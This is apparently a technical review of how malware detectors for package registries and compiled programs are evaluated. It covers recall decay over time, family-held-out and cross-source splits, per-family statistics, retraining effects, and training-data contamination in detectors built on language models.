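| Detector | Recall, 2021–22 | Recall, 2023 | Recall, 2024 | False positive rate, 2021–22 | False positive rate, 2023 | False positive rate, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 80.3% | 59.0% | 53.4% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 12.1% |
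| Random forest | 82.0% | 59.3% | 52.1% | 2.4% | 6.5% | 19.7% |
| Neural network | 80.6% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| EA4MP | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.5% | 5.1% | 19.0% | 26.5% |

EA4MP, which uses behaviour sequences and package metadata, kept the most recall. But by 2024 it was also flagging more than a quarter of the benign packages, so some of that recall may come from flagging more packages overall, and recall alone may overstate how well the detector aged.

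The rise in false positives is surprising because *LAMDA* (2025), a study of compiled Android apps from 2013 to 2025, found that the false positive rate stayed low and stable even as F1 fell on test data further from the training data. It attributes this stability to benign apps changing little. Either benign Python packages change more, or the popular packages that Gao and colleagues picked for 2024 differ from the earlier ones in some other way.

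For the three simpler classifiers, most of the loss in recall came in the first year. You would expect this if the training data contained many relatives of the 2021–22 test packages and few of later ones. The training set was also small, since the corpus has only 1,281 malicious packages from those two years, and a classifier trained on a larger set might have lost less recall over time.

The classifiers in this experiment used features that the team had chosen by hand, before it developed MalGuard's automatic method. The finished MalGuard was tested on a random split instead, so how quickly its recall falls over time is unknown.

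### npm detection rates by year

Guo and colleagues sorted the malware in their npm benchmark by publication date and calculated how much of it each tool detected. Three of the learned detectors lost a lot of ground:

| Detector | Earlier recall | Later recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAP (decision tree) | 87.15% (2021) | 39.49% (2023) |
| ProfMal | 90.42% (2021) | 65.93% (2023) |
| Cerebro | 76.61% (2022) | 27.04% (2024–2025) |

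Other tools' recall changed differently over time. GENIE's ranged from 3.79% to 72.17%, depending on whether its rules matched the attacks current at the time. IntelGuard, which looks up known malware, stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards. Packj's static mode never fell below 97%, but it flags so many benign packages that it would be unlikely to miss new malware.

GuardDog's recall dipped and then recovered to 91.42%. Guo and colleagues credit its developers, who update the rules by hand, and conclude that rules can adapt in a way that learned models can't. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the team ran one version of each tool on malware from every year, so GuardDog's rules were the same throughout.

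The recovery has at least two other possible explanations. The tested version of GuardDog may contain rules that its developers wrote after seeing the later attacks, in which case the recovery is partly leakage. Or malware may have shifted back towards patterns that the rules already covered. Guo and colleagues give the second explanation for SAP's partial recovery in 2024–2025, when attackers used install hooks more often. Measuring the value of updates would require running each year's version of GuardDog on the following year's packages.

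The yearly figures have other limits:

- They are recall only. They don't show whether false alarms rose or fell.
- The benign packages are the latest versions of popular packages, whatever the date of the malware. The benchmark therefore can't provide a fair precision or AUROC for each year.
- The early years may overlap with the tools' training data.

The overlap between SAP's training data and the benchmark could be large. Ladisa and colleagues took SAP's 102 malicious npm training samples from Backstabber's Knife Collection as it stood in October 2022. Guo and colleagues took 2,113 versions from the same collection for their benchmark, which may therefore include the 102 training samples and many of the near-copies that Ladisa and colleagues had removed. SAP would detect these easily, and they all date from 2022 or earlier.

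Cerebro has the same problem. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), which introduced it, lists 1,788 malicious npm packages from that collection in its dataset. Guo and colleagues say that Cerebro peaks on 2022 malware because its training data matches that period, but some of the test packages may be in the training data itself. If so, the early scores were too high, and the true decline was smaller than the table suggests.

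### Did malware become more like benign code?

Guo and colleagues blame "concept convergence" for the learned detectors' decline: malware became simpler and harder to tell from ordinary packages.

There is good evidence that malware became simpler. The average number of sensitive function calls per malicious package fell from 12.52 in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023. By 2024–2025, 12.6% of malicious packages made only one or two such calls, compared with 5.1% in 2021. About half of these minimal packages import only `child_process` and run a single shell command. That command can download and run a payload by itself, so a detector that looks for network functions in the JavaScript finds none.

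The share of malware that uses some form of evasion also fell, from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–2025. Guo and colleagues think SAP collapsed because encoded strings, which it had learned to treat as suspicious, became less common. The timing does not quite fit, because encoding fell from 16.6% of malware in 2021 to 2.9% in 2022 but rose to 5.3% in 2023, the year of SAP's worst result.

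Simpler malware is not necessarily closer to benign code, however. To show convergence, you would have to compare malicious and benign packages from each year, and the benchmark has no dated benign packages. The most direct test would be to train a new classifier on SAP's features, using malicious and benign packages from 2023, and test it on different campaigns from the same period. If it worked well, that would show the features still separate the classes and the old model is just out of date. If it failed, that would show the classes have converged, at least as far as those features can show.

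Nobody seems to have run this test, but the XGBoost version of SAP provides some indirect evidence. It used the same features and training packages as the decision tree but found 83.5% of the malware across all years, compared with 65.6% for the tree, though it also flagged far more benign packages. The features therefore probably still held some useful information about malware that the tree missed, but without yearly figures we can't tell whether that was true in 2023.

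ProfMal gives the argument some support. It came out in 2025 and had more recent training data than SAP, yet it also did badly on 2023 malware, so old training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But ProfMal builds graphs of how code behaves, and these capture little of an attack that is a command in `package.json`. If such attacks were especially common in 2023, ProfMal would have missed them for that reason, whether or not they resembled benign code.

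A few large campaigns could also have caused the low scores for 2023. Calculating recall per campaign as well as per package would help rule this out.

### Convergence as a form of concept drift

Convergence fits both the narrow definition of concept drift (a change in P(y|x)) and Le's broader one (a change in the joint distribution of features and labels), although Guo and colleagues contrast convergence with concept drift.

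Suppose a detector's only feature is whether a package contains encoded strings, and there are equal numbers of malicious and benign packages. Encoded strings appear in 1% of benign packages throughout, but in 90% of malware at first and 30% later.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a package with encoded strings is malicious | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Chance that a package without them is malicious | 9.2% | 41.4% |
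| Recall of a detector that flags encoded strings | 90% | 30% |
| False positive rate of that detector | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.645 |

A plain package is now more than four times as likely to be malicious as before.

Convergence is still a useful name for this kind of drift, because the drift limits what retraining can do. In the example, retraining can't raise the AUROC above 0.645, since the detector has no other feature to use. It needs a new one, such as the contents of the shell command. Suppose instead that attackers had replaced encoded strings with something that benign packages never contain, and that the detector already recorded it as a feature. The old detector would fail just as badly, but retraining would fix it.

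### What retraining recovers

The 2019 Android study shows how much fresh labels can help. The researchers tested Drebin month by month and added new apps to its training data after each test. In the cheaper versions, they labelled only the apps about which the detector was least certain:

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over 24 months | Drebin's AUT (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
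| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 709 of the 71,988 apps, about 1%, gave more than half of the improvement that came from labelling them all. The researchers cite an estimate that a typical company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps would take nine days, and labelling all of them would take 900 days, longer than the two years the test covers.

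Cerebro's developers ran the detector on new PyPI and npm uploads in 2023 and checked every package it flagged. They added the packages checked between March and June to its training data, then tested the retrained versions on packages the original had flagged between July and October. Precision rose from 7.2% to 58.2% on PyPI and from 32.2% to 80.7% on npm.

Most of the npm improvement came from the first update, which raised precision to 76.3%. That update contained 750 packages from March, when the team was monitoring only PyPI. Of these, 521 were false alarms and none were new npm malware. Cerebro had probably learned what ordinary uploads look like, since the benign npm packages in its original training set were among the most widely used in the registry. If so, much of the gain came from correcting a sampling bias and had little to do with the age of the training data.

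An earlier npm experiment suggests the same thing. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes Amalfi, a detector that its developers retrained daily for a week in 2021. On the first day, its decision tree wrongly flagged 932 of 23,452 new versions, or about 4%. The developers did not check all of these, so the true number may be lower. After they added that day's uploads to the training data, the tree wrongly flagged 22 of 13,849, or about 0.2%. Software can't have changed much overnight, but the training data had grown from a small collection of malicious packages and their benign versions to include a full day of ordinary uploads.

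A team can separate the two effects by including a representative set of benign uploads from before the cut-off date in the original detector's training data. Any further gain from retraining on later packages is then more likely to reflect real change over time.

Neither npm experiment shows what retraining did to recall. Cerebro's test set contained only packages that the original version had flagged, so it left out all the malware that version had missed. A new version could also have raised its precision while missing some of the real malware in the set. Amalfi's developers assumed that unflagged packages were benign and added them to the training data with that label. If Amalfi missed a malicious package, the next day's version was trained to treat such packages as benign. Checking a random sample of unflagged packages before each update would catch some of these mistakes and give a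 rough estimate of recall.

### Old families in new data

Attackers reuse code for years, so a malicious package uploaded in 2025 may be a near-copy of one from 2021. A detector can therefore do well on a temporal split by recognising old malware families, even if it would miss a new one.

Malware can also change within a family. *AndroTruth* (2025), a study of compiled Android malware, trained classifiers to name a sample's family and tested them on later samples from the families they were trained on. The classifiers did much worse than in tests with random splits.

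Recall can fall over time because new malware families appear, because old ones change, or both. Reporting recall separately for later packages with and without a close relative in the training data helps distinguish these causes.

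## Holding out families, sources and languages

A family-held-out split puts each malware family in either the training data or the test data, never both, so a detector can't rely on familiar malware. The same approach works for sources and programming languages. For example, a team can train a detector without code from one registry and then test it on code from that registry.

Most of the evidence comes from compiled programs, because few source-code collections have usable family labels. In *MASCOT*, only about 5% of the C and C++ specimens have a usable label.

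### Leave-one-family-out testing

A full test holds out each family in turn:

1. Put every malicious sample into a group, usually its family.
2. Take one group out of the data completely, along with any near-duplicates that have a different label or none.
3. Divide the other groups into training groups and tuning groups. Divide the benign projects into training, tuning and test sets.
4. Train the detector on the training data, and choose its settings on the tuning data.
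5. Fix the threshold on the tuning data, for example at the score that flags 1% of the benign tuning packages.
6. Measure recall on the held-out group and the false positive rate on the benign test set.
7. Put the group back, take out the next one and start again.

With hundreds of families, holding out a tenth of them at a time takes ten training runs instead of hundreds, and each family's recall is still measured with a detector trained without that family.

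The families used for tuning should be different from those used for training. Otherwise, the settings that score best may be the ones that best help the detector memorise the training families.

The threshold also has to be set on data without the held-out family. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*, show how poorly a threshold set on known families can work on a held-out one. Their system uses call graphs to assign compiled malware to a known family or reject it as unknown, which is a different task from detecting malware. They held out five families in turn and set the threshold to accept 95% of the validation samples from known families.

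The threshold worked as intended on new samples from known families, rejecting about 5.1% of them. But it rejected only 4.5% of the samples from held-out families, so it was no better than chance at detecting them. Catching 95% of the unknown samples would have required choosing the threshold with the test labels, and that threshold would also have rejected 91.6% of the known samples. Reporting only the 95% would have made a useless system look excellent. This is an extreme case, because the underlying classifier was poor even at naming known families.

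### Groups when labels are missing or wrong

Registry malware rarely has family labels, but there are several substitutes:

- **Clusters of near-duplicates** need no labels. However, they split a family whenever its author rewrites enough of the code.
- **Campaigns** link packages that share a payload, a contacted address or a burst of uploads. An actor who changes all of these will appear to be running two campaigns.
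- **Authors** group everything from one account or known actor. Attackers can easily open new accounts, so one actor may still end up on both sides of the split.

Even the simplest grouping can make a large difference. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *PyGuard*, a detector for PyPI packages. For the detector, they extracted the malicious code from 8,543 packages and found only 2,283 unique snippets.

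A cluster is usually smaller than a family, so recall will probably be higher on new clusters than on new families. Running the test with two kinds of group would show how much the choice affects recall.

Families can also share code. Godfather, an Android banking trojan, descends from another called Cerberus. If Cerberus stays in the training data, holding out Godfather measures how well the detector recognises a descendant of known malware. To measure recall on unrelated malware, a team has to hold out both. Either result is useful, as long as readers know which one it is.

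Existing family labels can be wrong too. *AndroTruth* compared automatic labels for Android malware with labels from expert reports. AVClass2 and ClarAVy, the labelling tools that *MASCOT* used, both assigned a family to 7,243 samples. On 25.4% of these, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts, so agreement between tools is weak evidence that a label is correct.

Holding out families requires samples to be grouped correctly, even if the family names are wrong. Classifiers trained on ClarAVy's labels matched the expert name for only about 60% of samples, but scored 86–87% on a measure that compares the groupings and ignores names. When the team kept only labels with a ClarAVy confidence of at least 0.6, the grouping score came within a point of the score achieved with expert labels, but this discarded about 40% of the samples.

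Splitting one family into two is a worse labelling error than merging two unrelated families, because it can put closely related samples in both the training and test sets. Merging only makes the held-out group larger. Unlabelled malware may also belong to the held-out family, so the safest option is to exclude it from training, although this reduces the amount of training data.

### Pooled and per-family recall

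Suppose a detector has these results on three held-out families:

| Family | Samples | Caught | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 891 | 0.99 |
| B | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

There are two ways to combine them. If family i has nᵢ samples and recall rᵢ, and there are K families, then

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{966}{1000} \approx 0.97 \qquad R_{\text{family}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i = \frac{0.99 + 0.80 + 0.30}{3} \approx 0.70$$

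Pooled recall estimates the share of malware the detector would catch if future malware had the same mix of families. The average over families estimates its recall on a family picked at random, which is more relevant to the next campaign. But the average counts small families as much as large ones, and recall on small families is uncertain. The detector caught three of family C's ten samples, so its true recall on that family could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

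Real collections are about as lopsided as this example. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, and identifies 6,787 malware families. Twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. In *AndroTruth*, ten of 187 families account for 52% of the samples.

A detector with high average recall can still miss most of one family, even when every family is the same size. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) used 100 samples from each of 670 Windows families. In cross-validation, a random forest using static features (those available without running the program) had a recall of 95.7% and made no mistakes on 36% of the families, but it caught only 40% of the samples of a virus called pioneer. Viruses usually attach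 their code to benign files, which probably makes the infected files look benign. Similarly, an attacker could add a few malicious lines to a copy of a popular library in a package registry.

A report should include the recall for every family, or at least the median recall and the number of families below some level, such as 50%.

### Uncertainty over families

Like packages from one campaign, samples from one family are not independent results. If you treated the samples in the example as independent, the standard error of the pooled recall would be

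$$\sqrt{0.966 \times 0.034 / 1000} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The three family recalls have a standard deviation of about 36 points, so the standard error of their average is 36/√3, or about 21 points. This figure is a much more realistic indication of how well anyone could predict recall on a fourth family.

With more families, a bootstrap gives a better interval. It draws K families at random with replacement, averages their recalls, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Repeated training runs don't count as extra families. Zhu and colleagues trained their system three times for each held-out family and averaged the three results before comparing families.

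They also point out how little five families can prove. If two methods are equally good, each family is as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all five favour the same method is

$$2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$$

Even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% significance level in this test. With six families, the smallest possible value is about 0.03.

### New families in EMBER2024

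Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. Its PR AUC on the full test set was 0.9971. They then removed all malware from the test set except 2,709 files from 75 families, each with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. On these files and the 303,000 benign test files, the PR AUC was 0.8992.

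These two scores are not directly comparable because PR AUC depends on the base rate, and malware made up half of the full test set but only 0.9% of the new-family test. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier had a recall of 94.5% on the full test set, which implies a precision of about 99%. With the same recall and false positive rate on the new-family test, it would catch about 2,560 malicious files and wrongly flag 3,030 benign ones. Its precision would be only 46%, even if the new families were no harder to detect.

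The team concludes that detection clearly gets worse on new families. That is probably true, but the drop in PR AUC can't show how much worse. A random ranking would score about 0.009 in this test, so 0.8992 is quite good. For a fair comparison, the team could draw 2,709 files at random from known families and test them with the same benign files. Comparing AUROC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, would also work.

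Another test in the study suggests that the classifier did worse on malicious files that no antivirus engine had flagged at first than on new families. With 6,315 such files and the same benign files, the PR AUC was 0.5722, even though the base rate was higher, at about 2%.

The 75 families may also have been fairly easy examples of new malware, because antivirus engines recognised them well enough for them to be given a family name. About 16% of the malicious files in the training and test sets have no family label, so the training set may contain some unlabelled relatives of the "new" families.

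### Unseen and barely seen Windows families

Dambra and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. After training on their 670 families, they tested the random forest on 18,000 malicious programs from about 1,500 other families. They report accuracy, but this test set appears to contain only malware, in which case accuracy is the same as recall:

| Features | Recall, known families | Recall, unseen families |
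| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic (recorded while the program runs) | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% |

On unseen families, recall fell by 14 points with static features and did not fall with dynamic ones. The team says that results deteriorated with both, but it seems to have compared the unseen-family results with accuracy on a mixture of malware and benign programs. The static result is more relevant here because most source-code detectors also work without running the program, though many of these static features were byte sequences that have no equivalent in source code.

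The unseen families were also rarer than the known ones, since none had reached 100 samples during collection. Part of the 14-point drop may therefore be due to differences between rare and common malware rather than to the families being unseen.

How the team chose the training families also mattered. In one experiment, it used very unequal numbers of samples per family. Static recall was 96.0% in cross-validation but 65.3% on unseen families, a gap that cross-validation alone would have missed. However, the unequal training set also had far less malware (4,821 samples instead of 16,611) and the same number of benign programs, so the imbalance between families is not the only possible explanation.

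Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, tested a slightly easier case, in which the detector is trained on a few samples of a new family. He used 57 Windows families and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each family, he reserved the ten newest samples for testing and trained on only the five just before them, along with tens of thousands of samples from the other families.

MalConv detected all ten test samples from 34 of the 57 families. Overall, it missed 60 of 570 samples, or 10.5%, with a false positive rate below 1%. It detected only one of the ten samples from the Vflooder family.

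This is a good result on average, but five training samples are enough to reveal a distinctive byte sequence, so recall without them would probably be lower. Ten test samples are also too few to estimate recall precisely for one family, since a detector with a true recall of 74% would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

### Later samples from known and new families

*AndroTruth* also divided its later samples into known and new families, with cut-offs at 2020, 2021 and 2022. On the known families, its two classifiers named the family correctly for only 8–33% of samples, compared with about 97% in random splits.

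Accuracy is meaningless for new families here because the correct name is not among the options, so the team checked whether samples from the same new family received the same wrong name. With the 2020 cut-off, one classifier gave a single known family's name to 41% of the new-family samples. With the 2021 cut-off, which gave it more training data, the share fell to 13%.

This classifier grouped new families about as well as known ones. It scored 61–65% on new families and 47–65% on known ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and random grouping scores about zero. It seems to have learned similarities that are useful even for families outside its training data.

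These results give little reason to worry about detection. A detector that mistakes one malware family for another still flags the sample as malicious, so its accuracy at identifying families can fall sharply while its recall for malware stays high.

### Deliberately harder splits

If detectors all score near 100%, a benchmark needs a huge number of samples to tell them apart. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing training and test families that make the task harder.

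They took 184 Windows malware families and trained MalConv on one family at a time, along with benign programs. They then measured its recall on every family, which gave a table M of 184 × 184 results. To build a split, an algorithm searches for ten training families and ten different test families such that

$$|M[t, v] - \tau| < \varepsilon$$

for every training family t and test family v. The target recall τ is 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a hard one. The tolerance ε starts at 0.05 and increases if the search fails.

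The team made ten splits at each level and reports these average scores, which it calls accuracy:

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Byte sequences | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |

The sample counts suggest that half of each test set was benign. A detector that flagged nothing would then be 50% accurate, so the lowest scores may be recall rather than accuracy.

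Simpler ways of choosing families did not work. When the team trained MalConv on the five families that had generalised best, recall averaged about 70% but varied enormously between test families. Increasing the number of training families to 35 made little difference. Training on the ten that had generalised worst gave nearly perfect recall on those ten and almost none on the rest.

Hard splits are useful for comparing detectors because they leave much more room for a better one to show an advantage. But the scores don't estimate recall on new malware in real use, since an algorithm picked the families for their difficulty. The scores may also be unfair to detectors that resemble MalConv. The team says that XGBoost produced a nearly identical table, which eases this concern, but MalConv and its variant still lost the most on the hard split.

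The same idea could work for registry malware if there were enough campaigns with many distinct samples. At present, there probably aren't.

### Training on one source and testing on another

A whole corpus can be the held-out group. The best design trains and tests a detector on every combination of two sources, A and B:

| | Test on A | Test on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Train on A** | 98% | 80% |
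| **Train on B** | 77% | 82% |

In this invented example, a detector trained on source A has 98% recall on A but 80% on source B. A detector trained on B reaches only 82% on B, so 16 of the 18 points are lost because B is harder, and two because the detector was trained on A instead of B. The training sets should be the same size, and the comparison needs the same false positive rate throughout.

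The malicious and benign samples both have to come from a new source. If the benign source stays the same, the detector may still be able to use a shortcut based on it. The team also has to remove samples that appear in both the old and new corpora, as many samples in registry datasets do.

### From Python to JavaScript

PyGuard is an encouraging example of transfer between languages. It translates function calls into abstract actions, so that Python's `urllib.request` and `requests.get` both become network communication. It then searches the sequence of actions for 304 patterns that all came from PyPI packages. If the patterns are inconclusive, a language model compares the code with similar known cases.

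Guo and colleagues tested PyGuard on 809 malicious and 953 popular benign npm packages. Its accuracy was 98.07% (about 34 mistakes), compared with 99.50% on held-out PyPI packages. Even if all the npm mistakes were missed malware, recall would be 95.8%, and if all were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 3.6%.

The small difference between the two accuracies is a poor measure of how much the change of language reduced performance. If the PyPI split ignored campaigns, the test set behind the 99.50% accuracy contains many copies of training packages, and the npm result may be the fairer test. But PyGuard's language model could already analyze JavaScript before the team mined any patterns. Running that model alone on the npm packages would show how much the Python patterns added.

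Zhao and colleagues report that MalTotal averages an F1 of 93.1% across five languages. This shows that MalTotal works on several languages, but it does not test MalTotal on a held-out language, because its language model had presumably already learned all five.

Comparisons between languages can also be misleading. In their pilot, the team gave a language model 50 malicious repositories in each language. The published rates imply these counts when the model received whole repositories:

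| Language | Source | Too long to read | Read but missed | Total not caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript | MalwareBench | 7 | 7 | 28% |
| Python | MalwareBench | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| Go | SourceFinder | 7 | 0 | 14% |
| Java | SourceFinder | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| PHP | SourceFinder | 23 | 1 | 48% |

The team's miss rates leave out the repositories that were too long, so Python and PHP look much better by those rates than in the last column. With the hand-cut slices, the model missed only one of the 250 samples, so length was a bigger obstacle than language. The table also confounds language with source, because the JavaScript and Python samples came from one collection and the rest from another.

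### From 2017 samples to 2025 samples

Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, decompiled Windows programs into C and asked language models whether the code was malicious. They tested transfer between an old corpus and a new one. The old corpus dates from 2017, and its malware consists entirely of backdoors. The new one has 120 malicious programs from 2025 and 28 benign ones, mostly drivers and system tools chosen because they behave a bit like malware.

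They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 of the old files and trained XGBoost on 1,200. Their counts for the 2025 files give these results:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 14.3% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 84.2% | 21.4% | 83.1% |
| XGBoost | 88.3% | 14.3% | 87.8% |
| Flagging every file | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

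In Chawla and Prasad's own counts, XGBoost classified 130 of the 148 files correctly and the fine-tuned model 123. Yet they give XGBoost's accuracy as about 74% and conclude that the fine-tuned model overtook it. The counts put XGBoost's accuracy at about 88%, down from 98.5% on the old corpus, so it transferred better than they report.

The last row shows why accuracy is a bad measure here. With so few benign files, flagging every file as malware would come within two points of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Each benign file wrongly flagged adds 3.6 points to the false positive rate, so the differences in that column are mostly noise.

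The two corpora differ not only in age but also in their sources, malware types and benign programs. The original Gemini model provides a rough control, because the researchers had not trained it on the old corpus. Its recall still fell from 74.4% on the old files to 59.2% on the new ones, at the same false positive rate. The new malware was apparently harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the training set, so XGBoost's decline is probably not all due to outdated training data.

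### Combining family and temporal splits

A temporal split shows that recall has fallen, and a family split shows that new families are harder. To find out how much each contributes, a team can measure recall in four cells:

| | Same period as training | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known family** | Recall on fresh samples of familiar malware | Adds change within families |
| **New family** | Adds unfamiliar families | Adds both |

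The team first chooses a cut-off date and a set of families with samples from before and after it. It trains on earlier samples from some of these families and holds the others out completely. It also reserves some earlier samples of the training families for the top-left cell, after removing near-duplicates. The team uses the same detector and threshold for all four cells.

Held-out families may be harder to detect than the rest. Rotating which families are held out solves this, because the team can then score the same test samples with two detectors, one trained with the family's earlier samples and one without. Any consistent difference in scores must come from the training data.

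Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Same period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known family** | 98% | 90% |
| **New family** | 80% | 60% |

Recall on known families falls by eight points over time, which suggests that those families changed, so adding fresh samples of them should help. In the same period as the training data, recall is 18 points lower on unfamiliar families than on known ones, and this gap later grows to 30 points. The 12-point increase suggests that the general signs of malware that the detector learned have also become less reliable, and adding a few recent samples of known families may not fix that.

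Families that first appeared after the cut-off can only go in the bottom-right cell. Results for these families are worth reporting separately because they may use techniques that no older family used.

The Windows test with 1,500 unseen families compares the two cells in the left column, while EMBER2024's new-family test belongs in the bottom right. An ordinary temporal test like TESSERACT's combines the two cells on the right. If p is the share of later malware that comes from new families, its recall is

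$$R_{\text{later}} = p\,R_{\text{new}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{known}}$$

The share of later samples that come from new families can vary widely. In *AndroTruth*, it was 79% with a cut-off of 2020 but only 23% with a cut-off of 2022. A detector with the recalls in the example would have an overall recall of 66% on the first mix and 83% on the second.

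## Testing detectors built on language models

Someone evaluating a detector built on a language model did not choose the model's training data and usually cannot inspect it. That data may include test samples or descriptions of them, a problem called contamination. Contamination can occur even if the evaluator trains nothing, and splitting the corpus carefully does not prevent it.

Detectors use language models in three main ways, and test data can leak into each by different routes:

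| Design | What the developer adds to the model | Where test data can leak in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | instructions | the model's training data |
| Retrieval | instructions and a store of reports on known malware | the training data and the store |
| Probe or fine-tuned classifier | labelled packages | the training data, the labelled packages and the choice of layers or settings |

A retrieval system finds stored reports similar to the code in question and adds them to the prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the code.

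### When contamination inflates a score

Malware repositories publish the code of many malicious packages, and security companies quote it in blog posts. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that gathered over 20,000 items of this material about npm and PyPI from 21 sources. Any of it could end up in a model's training data.

Contamination does not always raise scores. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate, write and summarise code. They distinguished training data that contains only the test inputs, only the correct outputs, both but in separate places, or both side by side. For two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, they compared test samples from the published training data with edited versions of the same samples. Only side-by-side pairs changed scores, raising them by about 6–22% for writing code and 7–18% for summarising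 it.

The team also trained two much smaller models from scratch and deliberately included test samples in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, even side-by-side pairs had no significant effect. When one of these models, GPT-2, did the tasks without fine-tuning, its scores were heavily inflated. Extensive fine-tuning seems to erase most of what the model memorised.

The study did not test malware detection, but its distinction between inputs alone and inputs paired with answers carries over fairly naturally. A package on a registry mirror is an input alone, while a blog post that quotes the package's code and calls it malicious is a pair. An advisory that lists the package's name is also a pair if the prompt includes that name. The effect on detection may be smaller, because the study's tasks reward reproducing a long answer and a malware verdict is a single word. A model that would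 catch 95% of the malware without having memorized any answers can gain at most five percentage points of recall from memorization.

### A cut-off test on PyPI

The usual remedy is to test on packages published after the model's training cut-off. In the PyGuard study, Guo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, whose cut-off they give as 1 June 2024. They compared a held-out fifth of their main PyPI corpus with 2,098 newer packages:

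| Detector | Method | Recall, older packages | Recall, newer packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | prompting | 98.4% | 78.8% |
| SocketAI | prompting in several rounds | 88.1% | 80.7% |
| PyGuard | mined patterns and retrieved cases | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| GuardDog | rules | 94.4% | 68.1% |
| OSSGadget | rules | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Bandit4Mal | rules | 48.7% | 94.4% |

GuardDog has no training data, yet its recall was 26 points lower on the newer malware than on the older malware, while Bandit4Mal's nearly doubled. The two sets must therefore differ in ways unrelated to what a model has memorised. Those differences could also explain GPT-4.1's 20-point drop in recall, which looks like contamination.

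A more basic problem is that the published error counts are inconsistent. GPT-4.1's results on the newer set fit 1,097 malicious and 1,001 benign packages, which matches the dataset description, but SocketAI's fit 858 malicious and 1,240 benign. The total is the same, so 239 packages seem to be counted as malicious in GPT-4.1's results and benign in SocketAI's.

GPT-4.1 missed 233 packages. Its recall on the 858 undisputed malicious packages was therefore between about 73%, if it caught all 239 disputed ones, and 100%, if every miss was a disputed one. Most of the fall in its recall could come from a difference in labelling. PyGuard's figures are also consistent with the smaller malicious class, so its 15-point lead over GPT-4.1 alone is not a fair comparison either.

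The dates are also too vague to show that attackers published the newer packages after 1 June, since the team collected them "through July 2024". Each model also has its own cut-off, and the team ran PyGuard on the same packages with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, which both came out after July 2024 and could have been trained on them.

*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, the paper that introduced IntelGuard, reports a test on 959 malicious PyPI packages published after January 2025, at least half a year after the June 2024 cut-off it gives for GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard's recall was 98.8%, almost the same as the 98.5% in its main PyPI test. This is good evidence that its recall on PyPI does not depend on the model having memorised the packages. The published precision and accuracy imply about 21 false positives among roughly 990 benign packages, or 2.1%, compared with 0.5% in the main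 test.

### Separating contamination from harder malware

A cut-off test is more informative with two models that have different cut-offs. Call them the old model and the new model. Let M be the packages published between the two cut-offs and L the packages published after both. Only the new model can have memorised anything about M, so an estimate of the effect on recall is

$$\left(R_{\text{new}}(M) - R_{\text{new}}(L)\right) - \left(R_{\text{old}}(M) - R_{\text{old}}(L)\right)$$

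Suppose the new model's recall falls from 96% on M to 88% on L, and the old model's from 90% to 87%. The old model's three-point fall reflects harder malware, so contamination accounts for the other five points of the new model's eight-point fall. This calculation assumes that the change in malware affects both models equally, so it works best with two versions of the same model.

Testers can also change the details that a model could have memorised. Obfuscation is a poor way to do this because it is itself a sign of malware. When Guo and colleagues obfuscated both classes with the same tool, GPT-4.1 still detected 98.8% of the malware but wrongly flagged 637 of the 1,019 benign packages. Replacing names and addresses with ordinary-looking alternatives would be a fairer test.

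### Why SocketAI and IntelGuard differ so much

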